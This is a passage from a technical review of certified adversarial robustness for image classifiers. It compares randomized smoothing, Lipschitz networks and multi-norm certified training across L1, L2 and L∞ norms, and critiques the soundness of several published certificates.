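The method certifies more images than the converted certificates do because, unlike them, it takes advantage of the attacker being weaker. Its practical value is less clear, since Levine and Feizi note that nobody has yet carried out such attacks and consider the defence a precaution. The construction cannot cover exponents above 1, because any mixture of widths gives a concave curve, while |δ|^p is convex for those exponents. Deterministic smoothing for L2 on images as large as ImageNet's therefore remained an open problem.

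### A claim of much higher L1 accuracy

Lin and colleagues report certified L1 accuracies far above all of these, but their method does not establish a sound L1 certificate. With their formula for uniform noise, they report 85.0% at radius 1 and 81.0% at radius 3 on CIFAR-10, and 66.3% and 49.9% at the same radii on ImageNet.

Lin and colleagues avoid running the network on noisy images by approximating it as linear around the original image and treating the resulting class scores as Gaussian. They then replace the distribution of class probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of non-negative numbers that sum to 1. They draw samples from the Dirichlet distribution, compute the Clopper-Pearson bound on p_A and insert it into the L1 formula. The bound accounts for the error from drawing a limited number of samples, but not for the difference between the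 Dirichlet distribution and the network's real votes.

Their theorem on the approximation does not fill this gap. It compares the Dirichlet distribution with the linearised Gaussian model, not with the network, and contains an unspecified constant. It also assumes that the scores vary little under the noise. To certify a radius of 3 with the ordinary uniform formula, λ must exceed 3, so the noise can shift a pixel by more than three times its full range. A linear approximation around the original image is not guaranteed to be accurate that far away. Lin and colleagues derive their theory for Gaussian noise and L2 and leave other noise distributions to future work.

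Their own comparison gives another reason for doubt. They trained their main CIFAR-10 network without noise. Ordinary uniform smoothing, applied to networks trained that way, certified 10.4% of images at radius 1, about the accuracy of guessing among ten classes. Sampling counts the votes that the certificate is supposed to describe, so if p_A were high enough to certify 85.0% of the images, 100,000 noisy copies would have revealed it.

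## Conditions under which a smoothing certificate holds

The L1 radius formulas for smoothing apply to any base classifier. A radius computed from them is valid only if the bound on p_A is valid, the noise follows the distribution in the theorem, and the smoothed classifier uses the same noise distribution at every input.

### How far sampling can reach

If all n noisy copies of an input get class A, the Clopper-Pearson lower bound on p_A at 99.9% confidence is 0.001^(1/n). A classifier with this p_A would still produce n votes for A one time in a thousand, so no valid method can give a higher bound at that confidence.

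| Samples, all in class A | Bound on p_A | Largest uniform radius | Largest Laplace radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.87λ | 2.0b |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 0.986λ | 4.3b |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 0.9986λ | 6.6b |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 0.9999λ | 8.9b |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999993 | 0.99999λ | 11.2b |

With uniform noise, the cap that finite sampling puts on the certified radius barely matters, because the ordinary formula never gives more than λ. The Laplace formula has no such limit, and each tenfold increase in samples raises the cap by 2.3b. Even so, the cap rarely determines the result. At the largest Laplace noise that Yang and colleagues tried, the cap was 9.4, but their Laplace networks certified only 3% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 4 because they classified too few noisy copies correctly.

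When the votes are split between classes, sampling reduces the certified radius only slightly. If 90,000 of 100,000 noisy copies get class A, the uniform radius is 0.794λ instead of 0.8λ, and the Laplace radius is 1.58b instead of 1.61b.

### What the 0.1% failure rate refers to

The failure rate is the probability, over the random noise samples, that the lower bound for one input exceeds the true p_A. If the bound is valid, the theorem covers every perturbation in the L1 ball, so trying many of them doesn't help an attacker. If the bound is too high, the certified radius is larger than the proof supports, though the prediction may still be constant within that radius.

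With a failure rate of 0.1% per image, a test on 10,000 images will have at most about ten bounds that are too high on average, which can change certified accuracy by about 0.1 percentage points. For all 10,000 bounds to hold together with 99.9% confidence, the failure rate must be one in ten million per image, which lowers the Laplace cap only from 8.9b to 8.0b. The 0.1% rate assumes a single run. If a developer repeats the procedure ten times and reports the highest bound, the failure rate may be up to 1%.

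Voráček and Hein (2022) point out in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* that the same noise samples can be reused for every image. Each certificate keeps its failure rate, but one unlucky draw may then make many certificates wrong at once. They also require that the base classifier's answers not depend on earlier calls. Otherwise, a program could pass the sampling test by returning one class for its first million calls, then return another class.

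The certificate applies to the majority class over the full noise distribution, while a deployed system takes the majority over a limited number of noise samples. Near the edge of the certified ball, p_A may be barely above 1/2, so a small sample can return the wrong class without contradicting the certificate. Voráček and Hein raise this point against an attack by Jin and colleagues, who reported false smoothing certificates. The attack appeared to count a bare majority of misclassified samples as success, and it tried many candidates, which made a chance success more likely. Voráček and Hein could not reproduce the result.

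### What better confidence intervals gain

The standard procedure certifies nothing when p_A is 1/2 or less, but bounding p_B separately avoids this. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, study how to divide the failure rate α among several bounds. Their radii are for Gaussian noise and the L2 norm, but their confidence intervals depend only on vote counts and therefore also apply to the uniform-noise radius λ·(p_A − p_B).

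A cautious approach gives each of the c classes a failure rate of α/c, which makes every interval wide when there are 1,000 classes. Delattre and colleagues use a first batch of votes to put the rare classes into one group, as long as that group has no more votes than the runner-up. They then use new votes to bound each group's share, dividing α by the number of groups.

Suppose class A gets 45% of the votes, the runner-up gets 30%, and 998 other classes share the rest. The standard procedure certifies nothing with either 100,000 or 1,000 votes. With 100,000 votes, bounding every class separately gives a uniform radius of 0.136λ, and bounding three groups of classes gives 0.140λ. With 1,000 votes, bounding every class separately gives a radius near zero, and bounding the three groups gives about 0.045λ.

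Delattre and colleagues warn that dividing α by two, because only two probabilities enter the formula, gives incorrect coverage. They are right if the same votes are also used to choose A. If earlier votes have already fixed A, as in the standard procedure, α/2 is enough. The true runner-up is then a fixed class, whose upper bound fails with probability at most α/2. The highest upper bound among all the rivals is at least as large, so it is valid too. In the example, this rule does at least as well as the grouping.

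Better intervals can also save computing time. Voracek's confidence sequences (2024) let a program check the bound repeatedly and stop once it is good enough. In Lin and colleagues' L2 comparison on noise-trained networks, the sequences cut the time per CIFAR-10 image from 9.8 to 1.2 seconds and changed certified accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points.

### False certificates from floating-point noise

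The smoothing theorem assumes noise with unlimited precision. A computer rounds the sum of a pixel value and its noise, and the possible results depend on the pixel value. Voráček and Hein illustrate this with an 8-bit number format in which −4.5 and −4.25 are neighbouring numbers. Adding them to 6.5 gives 2 and 2.25, so no noise value turns 6.5 into 2.125, although the format can represent it. A classifier can therefore use a value of 2.125 to rule out 6.5 as the original.

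Their demonstration uses a base classifier that takes a single number as input. It subtracts *a* = 210/255 from the input, adds *a* back, and returns class 1 if the result equals the input exactly. With unlimited precision, the answer would always be class 1. In floating-point arithmetic, noisy copies of *a* almost always pass this test, but only about 46% of noisy copies of 0 do. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5 and 100,000 samples, the standard procedure certifies a radius of 1.26 around *a*, or 1.9 with Clopper-Pearson bounds. Yet the smoothed classifier returns the other class at 0, which is 0.82 from *a* and therefore within both radii.

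The example also works for images if the classifier applies the test to one pixel value and ignores the others. A stronger version applies the test to every value and returns class 1 only if all of them could have come from one chosen image. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, the certified radius around that image is 3.81. When Voráček and Hein raised 512 randomly chosen values of each CIFAR-10 test image by 1/255, the share of votes for class 1 fell to 20% or less.

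Voráček and Hein also built a two-class CIFAR-10 classifier that gets 100% certified accuracy at L2 radius 3 on 1,000 test images, although each image has an adversarial example within L2 distance 1. A company could combine such a classifier with a normal network and use the false certificates to pass a robustness test whose images it knows in advance. They compare this to the car makers who programmed diesel engines to recognise emissions tests.

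They found no comparable failure in ordinary trained networks. In the main comparison, on 500 CIFAR-10 images, the standard procedure and their repaired version gave certified accuracies that differed by at most 0.4 percentage points.

### Whether the failure extends to L1 noise

Two of these examples are also false L1 certificates. The L1 and L2 formulas for Gaussian noise give the same radius, and a change to one value has the same size in both norms. The 512 small changes add up to an L1 distance of 2.0, inside the certified radius of 3.81. The adversarial examples for the classifier with 100% certified accuracy don't contradict an L1 certificate of radius 3, because they change thousands of values slightly and lie about 13 away in L1.

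Voráček and Hein did not run their test with Laplace or uniform noise. Addition causes rounding with any noise, so the theorem's assumptions fail in the same way, but how much can be inferred from the low digits depends on the program that generates the noise. In 2012, Mironov used rounding errors in a standard Laplace generator to break guarantees of differential privacy, the theory behind the first L1 smoothing certificates.

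Rounding the noisy image to a coarse grid before the network sees it removes most of the leaked digits, but the generator's own errors remain. The repair by Voráček and Hein avoids floating-point noise altogether:

1. Treat rounding to the nearest multiple of 1/255 as the first step of the base classifier. The theorem allows this because it holds for any base classifier.
2. Compute the probability of each rounded noise value with high-precision arithmetic.
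3. Draw the rounded values directly, using random 64-bit integers, and add them to the image as whole numbers.

For 100,000 copies of an ImageNet-sized image, the chance that any drawn value is wrong is below four in a million. With shared noise, the repair raises the time per CIFAR-10 image from 9.82 to 9.87 seconds, while drawing new noise for each image takes 31.7 seconds. In the single-number example, the repaired procedure certifies 0.6, which is less than the distance of 0.82.

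The repair is even simpler for uniform noise. It adds a whole number, drawn with equal probability from −m to m, to a pixel value between 0 and 255. Continuous uniform noise with λ = (m + ½)/255 gives exactly this distribution after rounding, so the L1 formula applies unchanged. At m = 255, λ is about 1.002 and each pixel has 511 equally likely noisy values. Levine and Feizi's deterministic method needs no noise generator when it certifies.

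Inputs that do not lie on a grid are a greater problem in L1 than in L2. One can move the input to the nearest grid point, certify that point, and subtract the distance moved from the radius. With 3,072 values and steps of 1/1000, this reduces the radius by less than 0.06 in L2 but by as much as 1.54 in L1. Steps of 1/100,000 lower the L1 reduction to at most 0.015.

### A noise level chosen for each input

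A large noise level λ allows a large radius but makes some images unrecognisable, which is a reason to choose λ separately for each input. In *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing*, Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2020) predict the class at a starting noise level, then adjust the noise by gradient steps to enlarge the certified radius for that class. For uniform noise, they maximise λ·(p_A − p_B).

The standard theorem does not cover the resulting classifier, because the theorem compares averages at x and x′ under the same noise, and this classifier may use a different λ at x′. Suppose the input is one number, and the base classifier returns B between 0.4 and 0.6 and A everywhere else. The starting λ is 0.1 and the largest allowed is 1.

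At x = 0, the predicted class under the starting noise is A. The best λ for A is 1, where p_A is 0.9 and the formula gives a radius of 0.8. At x′ = 0.5, every noisy copy under the starting noise falls between 0.4 and 0.6, so the predicted class is B, and the best λ for B is still 0.1. The prediction therefore changes from A to B at a distance of 0.5, inside the supposedly certified radius of 0.8.

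Alfarra and colleagues restore a guarantee by storing every input they have certified, with its class and certified region. If a new input lies inside a stored region of another class, they assign it that class and, if necessary, shrink its region to fit inside the stored one. If the input lies outside that region but the two regions overlap, they shrink the new region until the overlap is gone.

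In the example, if 0 arrives first, the memory stores A with radius 0.8. The input 0.5 then also gets A and keeps its own radius of 0.1, because the region of that radius around it already fits inside the stored one. If 0.5 arrives first, it gets B with radius 0.1, and 0 later gets A with radius 0.4. The answer for 0.5 therefore depends on the order of the inputs, which Alfarra and colleagues list as a limitation. Later inputs in a certified region are guaranteed to get the stored class only as long as the memory lasts. Two copies of the system with separate memories can disagree. An attacker who submits an input first can also store a region with the wrong class, and a genuine input that falls inside it will get that class.

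The table gives certified accuracy for L1 with uniform noise.

| Data set and noise level | Radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, fixed λ | 75% | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, λ chosen per input | 82% | 58% | 6% | 2% |
| ImageNet, fixed λ | 67% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ImageNet, λ chosen per input | 70% | 46% | 0% | 0% |

The fixed levels went no higher than λ = 1, which explains much of the gain at larger radii. Under the sampling cap, λ = 1 certifies a radius slightly less than 1, so both fixed-λ rows should be zero at radius 1. The 46% for CIFAR-10 probably reflects rounding. Yang and colleagues used larger fixed values of λ and certified 59% on CIFAR-10 and 49% on ImageNet at radius 1 with plain noise training. The gain at radius 0.5 is better evidence for the method than the gains at larger radii.

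Alfarra and colleagues never found two overlapping regions with different classes, so the memory changed none of their results. But they compared only test images with one another, and these usually lie far apart. An attacker would choose inputs close to a certified image, where a certificate based on per-input noise can fail.

### Whether a surrogate can replace the votes

Lin and colleagues report 76.1% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at L1 radius 3 for their method, Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, with the Laplace formula. In their comparison, ordinary smoothing of noise-trained networks reaches 7.1% with Laplace noise and 29.2% with uniform noise.

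Lin and colleagues argue that the radius formula holds for any valid lower bound on p_A, so the bound does not have to come from noisy images. They derive theirs from a Dirichlet distribution, which they fit to a linear, Gaussian model of the class scores and use as a surrogate for the votes. Their theorem compares the surrogate with that model when the scores vary little, and they maintain that such cases dominate certification.

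The theorem does not bound the error of the linear approximation, and Lin and colleagues justify that approximation only for small noise. With λ = 3, the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a typical L2 length of 96, whereas the L2 distance between an all-black and an all-white image is only 55.

The error can be large. Suppose the margin for A is 1 − 20·max(0, |x| − 0.1) and the input is 0. The margin is flat near 0, so noise does not affect the scores in the linear approximation. The surrogate's estimate of p_A is therefore 1, minus a small allowance for uncertainty in the last layer's weights, and with λ = 4 the certified radius is almost 4. But A actually wins only when |x| is below 0.15, which is true of less than 4% of the noisy inputs, so the smoothed classifier returns the other class even at the input itself.

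The approximation also uses only the variance of the noise, so it gives the same estimate of p_A for Laplace and uniform noise with the same standard deviation. But Yang and colleagues found that networks respond very differently to the two.

Noise training provides another check on the estimate of p_A. In ordinary L2 smoothing on CIFAR-10, it raised certified accuracy at radius 0.25 from 4.8% to 51.8%, because the network returned the right class on more noisy copies. Laplace-Bridged Smoothing gave somewhat lower certified accuracy on noise-trained networks. Lin and colleagues attribute this to class scores that fit the Gaussian model less well, but an estimate of p_A should rise when the network classifies more noisy copies correctly.

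The 76.1% is therefore not a lower bound on the certified accuracy of the actual smoothed classifier. It also does not certify a classifier that predicts with the surrogate, because the smoothing theorem assumes one fixed function averaged over shifted noise, while the surrogate makes a new linear approximation at every input. A developer could still use the fast estimate to choose which images to test, then certify them with the base classifier's actual votes.

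## How L1 certificates compare with L2 and L∞ certificates

A certificate in one norm implies certificates in the other two, because every ball contains smaller balls of the other shapes. Their size depends on d, the number of input values. For example, converting an L1 certificate to an L∞ certificate divides the radius by d, which is 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image.

### Converting a radius from one norm to another

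For any change δ to d input values,

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₁

with equality when only one value changes. In the other direction,

‖δ‖₁ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖₂ and ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞

with equality when every value changes by the same amount.

The L1 ball of radius r lies inside the L2 ball of radius r, which lies inside the L∞ ball of radius r. An L2 certificate therefore covers the L1 ball of the same radius. The largest L2 ball that fits inside an L1 ball of radius r has radius r/√d, where d is the input dimension (√d is about 55.4 for CIFAR-10). The largest L∞ ball that fits has radius r/d.

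| Certificate on a CIFAR-10 image | L1 radius it implies | L2 radius it implies | L∞ radius it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 radius 1 | 1 | 0.018 | 0.0003 (1/3,072) |
| L2 radius 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.018 |
| L∞ radius 8/255 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.031 |

The certificate alone guarantees no larger radius, because each inner ball already touches the surface of the outer one. An L∞ radius of 1/3,072 is about a twelfth of the smallest step in an image file, so an L1 certificate needs a radius of about 12 to cover a one-step change to every value. An L∞ certificate of 8/255 is also weak in L1, since it covers only eight steps in total if the attacker can divide them freely among the values.

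Converting between norms loses less when the attacker controls few inputs. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) certifies in L2 but states its attack budget in L∞, as a change of up to 0.05 to each feature the attacker controls. Covering that budget takes an L2 radius of 0.187, which corresponds to 14 features. With 3,072 features, the required radius would be 2.77. On one data set, certified accuracy falls from 76.2% at an L2 radius of 0.05 to 69.4% at 0.187.

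### What an L1 method has to beat

An L2 certificate is also an L1 certificate of the same radius, so an L1 method adds something only if it certifies more images than the best L2 method at that radius.

Above radius 1, the limited pixel range makes L2 certificates harder for L1 methods to beat. No value can change by more than 1, so the square of each change is at most its absolute value, and ‖δ‖₂² ≤ ‖δ‖₁. An L2 certificate of radius 2 therefore covers every valid image within L1 distance 4, and one of radius 1.41 covers those within about 2.

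The L2 figures below come from *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025). The tested systems add Gaussian noise, remove most of it with one step of a diffusion model, and classify the result. On CIFAR-10, the diffusion model has 50 million parameters and the classifier has 87 million. On ImageNet, the diffusion model has 552 million and the classifier has 305 million. The L1 figures are the best of those reported earlier for uniform and splitting noise.

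| Data set | L1 radius | Certified by an L1 method | L2 radius that covers it | Certified by an L2 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 74% | 0.5 | 57% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 63% | 1 | 29% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 51% | 1.41 | 11–20% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 36% | 2 | 7% |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 60% | 0.5 | 64% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 55% | 1 | 52% |
| ImageNet | 2 | 48% | 1.41 | 35–52% |
| ImageNet | 4 | 39% | 2 | 25% |

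Some entries are ranges because Sun and colleagues report results at radii on either side of 1.41 but not at 1.41 itself. Most of the L2 entries use off-the-shelf networks, with a noise standard deviation of 0.25 for CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5 and 0.5 for the other entries up to 1.41. The two entries at L2 radius 2 come from systems that choose the noise level for each image. All of them use 10,000 noisy copies per image and a failure rate of 0.1%.

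On CIFAR-10, the L1 methods certify far more images than the L2 method at every radius, although their networks are smaller. On ImageNet, the L2 method certifies more images at radius 0.5, so someone who needs an L1 guarantee there would do better to use the L2 system. The ImageNet gap reflects the choice of network as well as the norm, because the L1 results come from a ResNet-50 with only about 25 million parameters. With a large denoiser trained for uniform noise, the L1 method might certify more images there too.

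Sun and colleagues also choose the noise level for each input, with a sounder method than the memory of past inputs described earlier. A second smoothed classifier picks the level and is certified to make the same choice throughout a ball around the input. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii, and the two failure rates are added together. On CIFAR-10, certification takes 22.6 seconds per image instead of 14.1.

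### L2 certificates without noise

A known Lipschitz constant can also give a certified L2 radius. The rule that Brau and colleagues use gives a radius of margin / L in L1, margin / (√2·L) in L2 and margin / (2L) in L∞, where L is the Lipschitz constant measured in the same norm as the input.

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled such networks to two billion parameters in *LipNeXt*. The layers multiply by orthogonal matrices, which leave L2 lengths unchanged, and shift some features to neighbouring positions in the image. Training keeps the matrices orthogonal, so L stays at 1.

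The CIFAR-10 results at the usual L2 radii show how much generated training images help:

| Network and training data | Clean accuracy | Radius 0.14 | Radius 0.28 | Radius 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 million parameters, CIFAR-10 only | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| 256 million parameters, with generated images | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| 512 million parameters, with generated images | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

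At radius 0.42, the L1 methods do much better, because they certify 74% even at 0.5. At 0.14, LipNeXt's 81.7% is also a strong L1 result. The published L1 figures start at 0.5, so they don't show whether smoothing can match it. On ImageNet at L2 radius 1, the two-billion-parameter network certifies 22.4%, which is the best result for a network of this type but less than half of what Gaussian smoothing certifies.

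The design has no direct L1 counterpart. The square matrices that preserve every vector's L1 length are those that only reorder coordinates and flip signs, and the same is true for L∞. A network built from such layers could not mix its inputs, so L1 and L∞ Lipschitz networks need layers that shrink some changes to their input.

### An L1 and an L∞ certificate at the same input

Suppose a network has L1 and L∞ certificates of radii ε₁ and ε∞ at the same input. *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1* (Croce and Hein, 2019) derives the L2 radius that these two certificates imply, along with the radius for every other Lp norm between L1 and L∞.

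A change outside both balls has to move some value by more than ε∞ and has to total more than ε₁. The shortest such change in L2 puts ε∞ on one value and spreads the rest of ε₁ evenly over the others. The L2 radius implied by the two balls together is therefore

√(ε∞² + (ε₁ − ε∞)² / (d − 1))

For CIFAR-10 with ε₁ = 2 and ε∞ = 2/255, the union of the certified L1 and L∞ balls contains an L2 ball of radius 0.037. The L1 ball alone contains one of radius 0.036, so the L∞ certificate adds almost nothing to the L2 guarantee.

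The convex hull of the two balls, which also includes every point on a line from one ball to the other, contains a much larger L2 ball. Croce and Hein proved that the largest L2 ball inside it has radius

ε₁ / √(ε₁/ε∞ − α + α²)

where α is the fractional part of ε₁/ε∞. In the example the ratio is exactly 255, so α is 0 and the radius is 2/√255 = 0.125, which is 3.4 times as large. For a general p-norm, q replaces both the exponent 2 and the square root, with 1/p + 1/q = 1. The result does not depend on d, so its advantage over the plain union grows with the dimension. At the most favourable ratio of ε₁ to ε∞, it reaches a factor of about 3.8 for MNIST and 5.3 for CIFAR-10.

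The L2 case follows from the dual norms. Suppose the margin is a linear function with weights w and has the value m at the input. The L1 certificate means that m is at least ε₁·‖w‖∞, and the L∞ certificate means that m is at least ε∞·‖w‖₁. Multiplying the two gives

m² ≥ ε₁ε∞ · ‖w‖∞‖w‖₁ ≥ ε₁ε∞ · ‖w‖₂²

The last step holds because each wᵢ² is at most the largest absolute weight times |wᵢ|. So m is at least √(ε₁ε∞)·‖w‖₂, which gives an L2 certificate of radius √(ε₁ε∞). When ε₁/ε∞ is a whole number k, a function with k equal nonzero weights attains this bound.

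### Why the hull needs a linear margin

A linear classifier's decision boundary is flat, so if both balls lie on the side where the margin is positive, every line segment between them does too. A neural network's boundary can bend and cross those segments without entering either ball, so robustness on both balls does not guarantee robustness on the segments between them.

One ReLU is enough to show this. Let the margin for two inputs that start at 0 be

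1 − x₁ + max(0, 0.5 − x₂)

This margin is zero or negative exactly where x₁ is at least 1 and x₁ + x₂ is at least 1.5. The robust radius is therefore 1.5 in L1 and 1 in L∞. The convex hull of those two balls contains an L2 ball of radius 1.34, but the margin is already zero at (1, 0.5), which is at an L2 distance of only 1.12 from the origin.

Croce and Hein avoid the problem by working inside the linear region around the input, where no ReLU switches. They use the dual norms to compute the L1 and L∞ distances from the input to the region's boundaries and to the decision boundaries of its linear function. The smallest distance in each norm gives ε₁ and ε∞, so both balls lie inside the region and on the right side of every decision boundary. The region is convex, so the hull lies there too and the L2 certificate is valid. In the example, the ReLU switches at a distance of 0.5 in either norm,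 so the method certifies only 0.5.

### Training with MMR-Universal

On an ordinary network the nearest switching boundary is usually very close, so these certificates are tiny. Croce and Hein therefore add a training term, MMR-Universal, which pushes boundaries away by penalizing those closer to a training image than a chosen distance in L1 or in L∞. The penalty applies to several of the nearest switching boundaries and to all the decision boundaries. Training needs no L2 term, because the hull theorem links L2 distances to the other two.

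Moving the boundaries away also leaves fewer undecided ReLUs, which makes the network easier to certify outside its linear region. Croce and Hein certified the trained networks on the first 1,000 test images with Wong and Kolter's linear bounds and the mixed-integer program of Tjeng and colleagues. They counted an image as certified only if the proof succeeded for all three balls (L1, L2 and L∞).

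| Data set | L1, L2 and L∞ radius | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy for all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1, 0.3, 0.1 | 97.0% | 87.6% | 79.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1, 0.3, 0.1 | 81.4% | 56.5% | 47.1% |
| German traffic signs | 3, 0.2, 4/255 | 84.0% | 48.4% | 47.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2, 0.1, 2/255 | 53.0% | 36.2% | 35.4% |

On the traffic signs and CIFAR-10, the last two columns differ by only 0.8 points, so the proofs leave little unresolved.

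None of the ten other training methods certified more than 2% of the CIFAR-10 images for all three balls. This is weaker evidence against those methods than it seems, because most of them trained against a single norm, L2 or L∞, and none of the methods aimed at certification had an L1 term. The closest competitor is adversarial training against all three norms. It certified none of the images, but attacks fooled its network on only 57.1% of them, compared with 63.8% for MMR-Universal, and its clean accuracy was 64.6%. That network may well be more robust than MMR-Universal's, but no proof is available.

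MMR-Universal also compares well with smoothing on this task. A Gaussian certificate needs an L2 radius of 1.41 to cover all three CIFAR-10 balls, and at that radius the systems above certify between 11% and 20%. Splitting noise certifies 51% at L1 radius 2, but that certificate implies an L∞ radius of only 0.00065, a twelfth of the required 2/255.

### How far smoothing can reach in each norm

Yang and colleagues also proved a limit on smoothing in general. It applies to certificates that use only how often the base classifier returns each label. When d is large, no choice of noise gives such a certificate useful accuracy at Lp radii above the order of

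min(1, d^(1/p − 1/2))

| Norm | d^(1/p − 1/2) | Order of the limit | For CIFAR-10 | For ImageNet at 224 × 224 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | √d | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| L2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| L∞ | 1/√d | 1/√d | 0.018 | 0.0026 |

The formula describes how the limit changes with d and leaves out a constant factor, so the L1 certificates of radius 4 on CIFAR-10 do not contradict it. The limit shrinks as images get larger for L∞, but not for L1 or L2.

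With Gaussian noise, the √d factor arises because evidence of a shift adds up across pixel values. Shifting all d values by r is as detectable as shifting a single value by r√d, so the standard deviation needed to hide the shift grows in proportion to √d. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and p_A = 0.99, certifying an L∞ radius of 8/255 takes a standard deviation of 0.75 on CIFAR-10 and 5.2 on ImageNet. An L1 or L2 radius of 1 takes 0.43 on either data set. The noise does somewhat less harm on natural images, because neighbouring pixels have similar values and a network can average out part of it.

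Uniform noise works best against L1 attacks but is a poor choice for L∞. Shifting all d values by r leaves the two cubes sharing only a fraction (1 − r/(2λ))^d of their volume, so λ has to grow roughly in proportion to d instead of √d.

Up to a constant, the limit for L∞ equals an L2 radius divided by √d. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that converted Gaussian certificates give state-of-the-art L∞ results for smoothing. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) still cites that finding. Lin and colleagues also describe the certified radii in their L∞ experiments as inherently small.

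On CIFAR-10, an L2 ball must have a radius of at least 1.74 to contain the L∞ ball of radius 8/255. The best smoothing system in Sun and colleagues' table has a certified accuracy of 8.8% at an L2 radius of 1.75. In the multi-norm training experiments described below, a network trained for L∞ and certified by bound propagation reaches 36.3% at an L∞ radius of 8/255.

### Methods outside the limit

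The limit does not apply to exact verifiers and bound propagation, because they use the network's weights. It does not apply to Lipschitz networks either, because their certificates use the size of the margin. Lipschitz networks can still face a different limit in L∞, which *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* derives from simple logical functions.

One data set that represents logical OR consists of the all-zero input, labelled 0, and the d inputs that contain a single 1, labelled 1. Any two of its inputs are 1 apart in L∞, so a nearest-neighbour classifier has a robust radius of 1/2 at each of them.

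A standard Lipschitz network keeps the sum of each unit's absolute weights at or below 1, so each layer's L∞ factor is at most 1. Switching on one input moves a first-layer unit by at most that input's absolute weight, so the average movement over the d possible switches is at most 1/d. Later layers cannot raise this average, because the same limit applies to their weights. Classifying every input with a margin of m requires the two class scores to move by at least 2m in total at every switch, but on average they move by at most 2/d. The margin is therefore at most 1/d and the certified L∞ radius at most 1/(2d), which is 0.00016 for d = 3,072.

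In L1, a linear classifier reaches the full radius of 1/2 on the same data set, because the sum of all the inputs is 1-Lipschitz and rises by 1 whenever any input switches on.

For L∞, the remedy is a different kind of unit, such as one that takes the maximum of its inputs. The maximum is 1-Lipschitz in L∞ and also rises by 1 when any input of the all-zero image changes from 0 to 1. The paper's SortNet builds its units from sorted inputs, which include the maximum as a special case. Earlier networks whose units compute L∞ distances can represent every logical function with two layers, whereas a common alternative that only sorts pairs of values needs a depth proportional to d for some of these functions.

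### Certified training for several norms

Most certified training still targets one norm. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) considers only L∞ and calls that standard. The main recent exception is CURE, the framework in *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*. MMR-Universal produced deterministic certificates for all three norms five years before CURE, although the CURE paper calls its framework the first deterministic one for certified robustness in several norms. CURE's contribution is to combine modern certified training methods, which work on larger L∞ radii.

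CURE trains against L2 and L∞ attacks only, then measures L1 robustness. For each training norm, it searches for an adversarial example in a slightly smaller ball, then passes a small box around that example through the network to bound the loss. The box does not cover the whole ball, so the training loss is not a certificate, and a separate verifier has to certify the trained network.

The simplest versions add the two losses, take the larger one, or use each norm on half of every batch. CURE-Scratch adds two refinements:

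- Bound alignment makes the pattern of output bounds similar under both norms, on images that the network already certifies in one of them.
- Gradient projection mixes in the part of an ordinary training update that points the same way as the certified update.

CURE-Finetune starts from a network trained for L∞ and applies bound alignment for a fifth of the usual training time.

The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last column counts the images certified in all three norms.

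| Training | Clean | L∞, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 | L1, 1.0 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ only | 51.8% | 36.3% | 6.0% | 3.8% | 3.5% |
| L2 only | 78.6% | 0.0% | 56.5% | 75.8% | 0.0% |
| Sum of both losses | 51.3% | 23.9% | 34.0% | 38.6% | 21.4% |
| CURE-Scratch | 49.5% | 34.2% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 26.3% |
| CURE-Finetune | 40.2% | 30.2% | 30.8% | 34.8% | 29.3% |

These conversions explain why training for one norm carries over so badly to another. An L∞ certificate of 8/255 implies an L2 radius of 0.031, far below 0.5, and an L2 certificate of 0.5 implies an L∞ radius of 0.009, less than a third of 8/255. The 0.0% reflects only a failure to certify, so some of those images may still be robust.

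The accuracy lost by adding a norm depends on which norm the developer starts with. Compared with L∞ training, CURE-Scratch loses 2.1 points of L∞ accuracy and 2.3 points of clean accuracy, but raises L2 accuracy from 6.0% to 28.1%. Compared with L2 training, it loses half of the L2 accuracy and 29 points of clean accuracy. Most of this loss comes from the L∞ guarantee at 8/255, and the L∞-only network has it too. CURE-Finetune certifies the most images in all three norms, but its clean accuracy is only 40.2%.

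The trade-off is milder on MNIST, with radii of 0.3 in L∞, 1 in L2 and 2 in L1. CURE-Scratch certifies 70.5% of the images in all three norms, compared with 38.5% for L∞ training, and its clean accuracy is only slightly lower, at 98.0% instead of 98.7%. The refinements in CURE-Scratch do not always help, however. On a reduced version of ImageNet with much smaller radii, the simple half-batch version did best, with 23.5% against 22.4% for CURE-Scratch.

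The L1 results are harder to trust than the others. A certified accuracy of 75.8% at L1 radius 1 would be far above the 63% that splitting noise reached, and only 2.8 points below the network's clean accuracy. The paper's list of verifiers includes α,β-CROWN for L2 and L∞ but none for L1. Until someone repeats the measurement with a stated method, the figure is weak evidence that L2 training is the best way to get L1 certificates.

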